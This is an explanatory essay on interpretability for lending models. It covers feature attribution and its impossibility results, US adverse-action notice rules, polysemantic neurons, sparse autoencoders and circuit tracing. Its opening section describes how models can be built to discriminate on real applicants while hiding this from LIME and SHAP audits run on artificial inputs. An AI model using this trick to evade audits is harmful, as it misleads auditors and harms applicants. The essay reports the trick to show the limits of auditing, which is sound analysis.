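LIME and SHAP query a model with artificially altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that discriminated by race or gender on real cases but not on the artificial ones. The explanations often listed harmless features as the most important and left out race or gender, which had decided the real cases. The deception worked better on LIME than on SHAP.

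Later researchers made such deception harder by generating more realistic altered cases. Still, if the developer knows how the auditor will test the model, a clean attribution is weak evidence that the model doesn't discriminate. In the mortgage case, changing the addresses on real applications remains the safer test.

### Why some methods can do no better than guessing

The tests so far use particular networks, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. The limit concerns questions about how a model behaves near one case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score, or whether the score depends on income at all for that applicant.

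Suppose two lenders' networks use only income, and an applicant earns $50,000. The baseline consists of two people, who earn $20,000 and $80,000.

| Income | Lender 1's score | Lender 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $49,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $51,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $80,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average baseline score is 0.3 for both lenders. Since income is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in both cases. A small raise would help the applicant with lender 1 and hurt them with lender 2, but someone who sees only the 0.2 can't tell which lender it came from.

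For linear attribution methods, the same two lenders are a counterexample with any number of features. If a network receives a hundred features but its score depends only on income, a linear method has to give income the same attribution as in the one-feature model.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that takes an attribution and returns a verdict, such as "the score rises" or "the score falls". Its reliability has two parts: the probability of a correct verdict for the rising models and for the falling ones, taking the worst case of each. The theorem is that

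reliability on rising models + reliability on falling models ≤ 1

A coin flip has a 0.5 chance of being right whether the model rises or falls, so its two chances add up to 1. Always answering "rises" gives the same sum, because it is right about every rising model and wrong about every falling one. No test that works from the attribution can achieve a higher sum, because for every rising model there is a falling one with the same attribution, and the test has to treat both alike.

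The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. The lender's model must also come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but it excludes linear models, which most methods describe correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to the toy lender, because its yes-or-no facts can't vary around the applicant's value.

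Lenders can also require the score never to fall as income rises. That rules out lender 2, but the applicant then knows the direction without any attribution. The applicant still couldn't tell from the number 0.2 whether the score is rising or flat at $50,000.

Lender 2 may seem contrived, but attributions also fail on simple random curves and on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a very simple family of curves, with the coefficient drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and found the right answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but all the methods were near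 chance on the images.

People do use attributions in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' measured survival, but the theorem shows that this doesn't follow.

Users can still measure a feature's effect in other ways. The gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes. For larger ones, the user can change the feature and run the model again. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, enough random trials give a guarantee. With one set of limits, the paper's formula implies that five trials detect an effect of a single feature more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that may change together, the paper's estimate is about 20,000 trials. The guarantee is hard to apply to large networks because few developers could state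 the maximum rate of change.

### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang raise a different objection, which also applies to yes-or-no features. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason for the decision, and irrelevant otherwise. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a small decision tree with four features in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value.

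The toy lending rule has a milder case. Applicant E has a clean record and nothing else, and the lender refuses the loan. The sufficient reasons are {no I, no S} and {no I, no G}. The clean record is in neither, since E would also be refused with a default. With all sixteen possible applicants as the baseline, the Shapley values are:

| | N | I | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
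| In a sufficient reason? | no | yes | yes | yes |

The irrelevant clean record has an attribution of greater magnitude than the savings or the guarantor. If the lender relaxed the rule to accept a clean record plus any one of the other three facts, the clean record would rank first, with 0.27 against −0.23 for each of the others.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs more functions for which Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) finds cases of this in public datasets, though the values are more trustworthy on one of the datasets, where nearly all the features are relevant.

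A defender of Shapley values could argue that the value for E's clean record is positive, so the record counts in E's favour and nobody would give it as a reason for the refusal. The record also matters in practice, because E would need it to benefit from a new job. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects the appeal to signs on the grounds that an irrelevant feature plays no part in producing or changing the output.

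Another applicant, F, shows why the sign of a Shapley value isn't enough to identify the reasons for a refusal. F has a default on record, a steady income and a guarantor, but no savings. The only sufficient reason for refusing F is the default. Savings are irrelevant, because with a clean record F would qualify through the income. Yet savings have a Shapley value of −0.03, the only negative value apart from the −0.40 for the record. A lender that listed every feature with a negative value would tell F to save money, even though saving could not get F the loan.

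Marques-Silva and colleagues have proposed keeping Shapley's formula but changing how it values a set of facts. A set is worth 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't, rather than the model's average output. E's values then become 2/3 for the lack of income, 1/6 each for the lack of savings and of a guarantor, and 0 for the clean record. For F, the default gets 1 and everything else 0. A related proposal scores each feature by the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. Both proposals fix the problem by definition, but they require checking whether a set of facts guarantees the output. These checks are fast for a single tree but not for ensembles and networks, the models for which people most need attributions.

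### What American law requires in a refusal

Lenders have to send refusal letters before this debate is settled. Congress introduced the duty to give reasons in 1976. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, consumers should learn the reason, such as a recent change of job, rather than only that they didn't meet the lender's standards.

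The current rule is in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B. *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally requires a lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so citing internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

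The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
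- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- If a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the letter must name it.

None of this depends on the type of model. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists among them two circulars on refusal notices, one specifically about complex algorithms. But the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the withdrawal did not question the documents' conclusions, and the regulation itself still applies. The July 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B didn't remove the duty to give reasons either.

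Critics think supervision is too weak. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued new AI guidance. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the guidance doesn't address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

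### From attributions to a refusal letter

The commentary accepts various methods of choosing the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who just passed. On the toy lender's scorecard (3, 2, 1 and 1 points for N, I, S and G), two kinds of applicant have exactly the 5 points needed: B, and someone with only a clean record and a steady income.

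| | N | I | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average points of those who just passed | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C's shortfall | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| F's shortfall | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A clerk forgot to enter C's savings. C's letter lists income and savings, so C can spot the mistake. F's letter would list the default and perhaps the savings. The official method therefore has the same flaw as the Shapley values, even for a scorecard that anyone can read.

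A boosted ensemble or a network has no separate points for each factor, so lenders need an attribution method. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares the refused applicant with each of a set of applicants who passed, and averages the resulting Shapley values. For a simple scorecard, this reproduces the official calculation exactly. Averaging also prevents a lender from choosing the one comparison that leaves out a factor it would rather not mention, such as savings. The paper replaces related fields as a block, which helps with correlated features, but warns that adding up TreeSHAP's values for the separate fields doesn't generally give the value of the block. It doesn't check whether the mixtures of two applicants created by replacing fields are plausible.

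Attributions also depend on which output the lender explains. If it explains C's points, income counts twice as much as savings, but if it explains the decision, the two count equally.

By law, the reasons a lender gives may relate only to factors the model actually scored, which settles some choices that the mathematics leaves open. The lender shouldn't use the conditional form of Shapley values, because it can assign importance to a feature that the model never receives. When a ranking can't be both faithful and stable, the lender needs a faithful one, because a ranking averaged over many retrained models might include a factor that the model in use ignored.

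The regulation doesn't define "principal reason" mathematically, so other choices remain open. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues from the law's purpose that the letter must represent the real grounds of the decision. Otherwise a lender could give a harmless reason when the actual basis was a protected characteristic. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that show a Shapley ranking alone can't guarantee that the letter gives the real grounds.

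Lenders should therefore treat attributions as a list of candidates and test each one on the model. For F, the lender would find that adding savings alone doesn't change the decision, and that correcting the record gets F the loan with or without savings. So the savings don't belong in the letter. If there are only a few candidates, a program can quickly try every combination. It should use realistic replacement values, and the result covers only the values it tries. A lender with a small tree could skip the attributions and compute the contrastive explanations exactly.

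Even a correct list of reasons may not reveal an error in the data. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 addresses this problem more directly. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. C would then see that the savings were missing, whichever reasons the lender gave in the letter.

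## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

Attributions to input features don't explain what happens between the input and the output, so researchers try to work out what, if anything, the neurons of a trained network represent.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would fire (produce a strong output) only for one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported many neurons like this in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Some detect curves, each at a particular orientation, and the evidence for these is stronger than for most later claims about a neuron's meaning. As the researchers rotated a picture, one curve neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also worked out from the weights how these neurons detect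 curves. When they set new weights by hand to follow the same method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Another neuron in InceptionV1, numbered 4e:55, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To find out whether these have something in common, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, in which a program keeps adjusting an image to make the neuron fire more strongly. The images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The researchers concluded that the neuron responds to each of these separately, not to some subtle property they share, and called such neurons polysemantic.

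Polysemantic neurons make both outputs and weights ambiguous. Suppose a neuron in a bank's network fired for applicants who had recently changed jobs and also for applicants from poor areas. An auditor who saw it push an application towards refusal couldn't tell which of the two was responsible. The weights between such neurons are even more ambiguous. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

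Neurons in language models looked even less readable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%).

### Three concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting concepts share neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose outputs n₁ and n₂ can be positive or negative, and the network needs to keep track of cats, cars and poems. It can give each concept its own pair of outputs: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for poems. A later layer can then recover the concepts with three weighted sums:

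- cat = relu(n₁)
- car = relu(−0.5n₁ + 0.87n₂)
- poem = relu(−0.5n₁ − 0.87n₂)

If several concepts are present, their pairs add up.

| Present in the input | n₁ | n₂ | Cat | Car | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| poem | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, yet the network can distinguish the three concepts perfectly when only one is present. When two are present, each comes out at half strength, and when all three are, the outputs cancel. This interference matters little if the concepts are rare. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 3 of every 10,000 inputs. A layer with thousands of neurons could represent far more concepts than it has neurons, with little interference.

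A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways polysemanticity can arise. For instance, a network could store two concepts in two neurons, with (0.71, 0.71) for cats and (0.71, −0.71) for cars. Each neuron would respond to both concepts, but the two neurons would have room for both without interference.

### How sparse autoencoders pull concepts apart

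If concepts share neurons, one can try to separate them again. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a few active "learned features". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual design, which works as follows:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the list of numbers x that represents each token at one layer.
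2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature values, z = relu(Wx + b). Most of them should be 0.
3. A decoder rebuilds the original list as a sum, x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c. Each learned feature has its own direction d, which is a list as long as x, and c is a constant list.
4. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

   (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the feature values)

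   where a larger λ leads to fewer active features. Some designs, such as TopK, instead allow a fixed number of features to be active.
5. A language model looks at texts in which a feature is active and writes a label for it.

In the two-neuron example, a good autoencoder would learn three features. Its encoder would contain the formulas for cat, car and poem, and its decoder would contain the pair of outputs for each. Given (−0.5, 0.87), it would activate the car feature and rebuild the pair exactly. Given (0.5, 0.87), the pair for a cat and a car together, it would activate both features at half strength and rebuild only (0.25, 0.43).

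Real autoencoders are much bigger. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens, and for the small language model Gemma 2 2B they turned each list of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 feature values.

Early autoencoders found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small language models, and later researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) lists some typical labels, such as "references to specific tech products and their features" for a feature in Gemma 2 2B. In an example from a smaller model, four features are active on the word "growing", and the two most active capture its form, the "-ing" version of "grow".

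### Readable features that may not belong to the network

An autoencoder never rebuilds a model's activity exactly. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's activity at a single layer with an autoencoder's version usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a decision with learned features can require autoencoders at several layers, which may add further errors. A list of active features may therefore leave out the part of the activity that determined the decision.

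An autoencoder can also reconstruct its data well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by inventing 3,200 concepts, some common and some rare, and storing them in lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 concepts active at a time. Because they had invented the concepts, they could check which ones each autoencoder found. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the concepts, almost all of them common ones. The best design, TopK, found 43%. When all the concepts were made equally common, TopK found nearly all of them, while one of the other designs found only 3.

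Nobody knows the right answer for a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at random values or could change only slightly from them.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels fit | 0.90 | 0.87 |
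| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The result means that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are the network's own. It doesn't prove that the features of ordinary autoencoders are meaningless, because the researchers trained the remaining weights of the partly random versions, which therefore still learned something.

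Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations of random, untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

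An autoencoder can find readable features even in a random network, because the network still turns the same word into the same numbers every time. It can learn a feature for "court", for example, that fires reliably in legal texts. Such a feature describes the text, not anything the network has learned to do with it. Similarly, an auditor could learn from a feature labelled "poor neighbourhood" in a lender's model that an application mentions such a neighbourhood. The auditor would still have to find out whether the feature affected the decision, for example by switching it off.

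Learned features also depend on chance. Transcoders are relatives of autoencoders that imitate what a block of neurons does to its input. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders twice from different random starting points and looked for features that appeared both times. In the largest version, only about 22,000 of a million features did, and about half of those were near copies of single neurons in the original model. If the most reproducible learned features are often neurons, researchers may not have needed to look beyond the neurons.

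### Were the early examples misread?

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks he and his co-authors misread their evidence. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons have understandable meanings, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the internals of AI models.

The cat-and-car neuron is one of the examples he reinterprets. He says it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. This contradicts the earlier reading of the feature visualizations, and it isn't obvious how a V shape would explain why the neuron fires for cat legs.

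Cammarata's other example is the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In InceptionV1, a car detector passes its output to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. He and his co-authors had thought that the network was storing the car among the dog neurons so that later layers could retrieve it. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second example.

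The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata trained versions with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the small ones should have mixed them the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific kinds. This is a problem for the view that a shortage of neurons forces networks into superposition, at least for image networks. It doesn't settle what happens in language models, which have to represent many more things.

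Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing of meanings in language model neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these inputs were unrelated, although each developed from the one before.

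Readers have taken the essay as support for three different claims: that people can describe a neuron, that they can explain a decision, and that they understand a whole model. The evidence for each claim is much weaker than for the one before it.

### Describing a neuron

In current language models a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

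This is far from the 1.7% for GPT-2, but the two figures come from different models, tools and standards. Cammarata says the number depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. For instance, one neuron's strong activations are about the Titanic, while its weak ones include other voyages and steam engines. Whether this counts as one job or several depends on how strict the judge is.

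His colleagues have published more objective tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write a description of each neuron they studied. Cammarata is a co-author, so this is not an independent check of his essay. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model that had read a neuron's description could tell passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
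- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its output with values guessed from the description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the recoverable damage.
- Using the descriptions, the agents wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison passages were random. If a neuron fires for Colorado, even the vague description "places in America" would separate its passages from most random ones. The 73% is better evidence because the guesses have to be right for each token, and because the test measures whether they can replace the neuron in the model. Still, more than a quarter of the recoverable damage remained, and the 73% covers only strong activations.

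Weak activations are harder to describe. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easily one can tell the texts that activate one neuron from those that activate others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse over the whole range.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found concepts for which no single neuron was enough. They tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to 0% for single neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, but none was specific to "red". Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did pick out the colour. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic, but they are not sure that the original model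 represents the features the transcoder found.

Some neurons look more coherent when judged by what they add to the model's output instead of what makes them fire. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the list that represents the token. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, translated these contributions into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

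Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This measures something different from Cammarata's 90%. The "John" neuron passes their test even though it fires in two unrelated situations. Similarly, a neuron that adds "refused" to a lender's output might fire for missed payments in one application and for an address in another, so an auditor who knew only what the neuron adds would have the same difficulty as with the cat-and-car neuron.

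Descriptions of neurons are already good enough for some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

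### Explaining a decision

Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a decision could depend on too many neurons to explain. An experiment by Tigges and colleagues gives some hope that the number is manageable. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts of their mixture-of-experts model, its loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

The share of neurons kept depends on which ones are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that the experiment kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts, or 7.8%, but left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and lowers the share to 12%.

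inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons per token each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number of neurons needed still rose steeply.

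| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token, at one per second, would take more than three days, while the path through a decision tree with a million leaves has 20 questions.

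This comparison is somewhat unfair to networks, because the 286,000 neurons preserve nearly everything about the model's predictions, including its preferences among words irrelevant to the decision. Answering a narrower question may take far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

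However, a small average loss can hide a large change in one decision. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, and removing weak activations may barely affect those predictions while changing "approved" to "refused" in a borderline application. An auditor who wanted to explain that decision using only the strongest neurons would first have to check that it stays the same without the others. Bushnaq's point about autoencoders also applies here, since a seemingly small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in the computing power used for training.

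Facts also seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. Each part of the explanation may therefore be readable, even though no single neuron is the reason for the answer.

### Understanding a whole model

Cammarata writes that the retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He doesn't claim this about large language models, but some of his readers did, and several researchers objected to the excitement. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly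 changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function can be described. Hilton's organisation, which released AlgoZoo, wants something closer to a full account of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Its researchers believed they had come close to that only for networks of up to 32 parameters. By that standard, labelling every neuron in Qwen3-32B would be only a start, since the labels don't explain how the neurons work together. According to the same summary, Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

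The labels may also fit only the kinds of text that researchers have tried. In mixture-of-experts models, neurons look unusually selective partly because each expert receives only some of the tokens. When inneratom-ai used a simple clustering program to sort the same tokens in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective, which means that much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the result may differ.

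People often want to understand a whole model so that they can predict what it will do in untested situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) therefore calls for testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that any explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict that behaviour better than they could by just reading the prompt.

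## Tracing an output through neurons and weights

A neuron can fire without affecting a particular output, so researchers test for an effect by changing something inside the network and seeing how the output changes. They hope to narrow the computation down to a circuit, a small set of connected parts that carries out the task.

### Switching neurons off and swapping their values

These experiments are easiest to follow in the version of the toy lending network whose two neurons match the two ways of qualifying for a loan:

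- income neuron: relu(N + I − 1)
- savings neuron: relu(N + S + G − 2)

The lender approves an applicant if the two neurons' outputs add up to at least 1. Both neurons output 1 for applicant A, who has all four advantages, and 0 for applicant C, whose application lists only a clean record and a guarantor.

Ablation switches off part of a network. If we set the income neuron to 0, A's total falls from 2 to 1 and A still gets the loan. The same happens if we switch off only the savings neuron. A loses the loan only if we switch off both, so somebody who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

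In a large network, a neuron may rarely be 0, so setting it to 0 may make the network fail because its internal state is unusual. Researchers therefore often use mean ablation, which sets the neuron to its average over many inputs. Over the sixteen possible applicants, the income neuron averages 0.25 and the savings neuron averages 0.125.

Activation patching instead gives a neuron the value it has for a different input. Both neurons are active for A and neither is active for C, and one active neuron is enough for approval. If we run the network on A but give one neuron its value for C, A still gets the loan, so that neuron looks irrelevant. If we run it on C but give either neuron its value for A, C gets the loan, so that neuron looks decisive. Both results are correct, because the effect of changing one neuron depends on whether the other is active.

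Patching is especially useful with two inputs that differ in one respect, such as two mortgage applications that are identical except for the address. Any effect on the decision then comes from how the network handles the address.

The drawback is that each test needs its own run of the network. Testing all 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 on a single prompt would take 307,000 runs, and testing every pair would take about 47 billion. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects:

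estimated effect = (new value − old value) × slope of the output with respect to the neuron

One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all the neurons. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists three weaknesses of patching and its approximations: slow runs, approximation errors and, for some methods, a need for nonzero gradients. The need for nonzero gradients would be a problem in the toy network if its output stopped rising once the total reached 1. A's total is 2, so both slopes would be 0, as the gradients for A's input features were in the other version of the network.

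### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers first choose a number m that measures the behaviour they want to explain. For a model that continues "The parents", m could be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Arora and colleagues use two measures:

faithfulness = (m with everything outside the circuit ablated − m₀) ÷ (m for the full network − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) ÷ (m for the full network − m₀)

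Here m₀ is the value of m when every part under study is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so completeness is best when it is low, despite its name. This measure is unrelated to the completeness axiom for attributions.

Let m be 1 if A gets the loan and 0 otherwise, and let ablation set neurons to 0. The income neuron alone has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough for A's approval. But its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because A still gets the loan when this neuron is ablated. A circuit with both neurons has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. So a faithful circuit may contain only one of several reasons for an output, and the completeness score can show that there are others.

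Even a faithfulness of 1 guarantees less than a sufficient reason does, because the score tests the circuit with the rest of the network in only one state.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to map the steps between a prompt and the next token. They start by replacing the model's neurons with the learned features of a transcoder, which can take the place of a block of neurons because it imitates what the block does to its input. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the network's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones:

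predicted output of block ℓ = sum of the contributions of all active features from layers 1 to ℓ

Training a transcoder minimises its prediction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

The researchers replace the model's neurons with transcoder features and call the result the replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time can't explain individual outputs.

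For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a corrected version by adding back the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real output of each block. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because adding back the errors would produce it with any features.

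An attribution graph describes the corrected version. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. An edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another:

edge = activity of the source × weight from source to target

When the attention patterns and a few other quantities are held fixed, these contributions add up to the feature's total input. For example, if a "Texas" feature received 3 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −0.5 from an error, its total input would be 3.5.

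Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a program calculates how strongly each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes, and removes the weakest. This pruning usually leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. For one prompt about an acronym, the researchers compared four levels of pruning using a score that measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph.

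| Nodes kept | Score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. These groups make the published diagrams readable but depend on the researchers' judgement.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first. The graph contains these steps:

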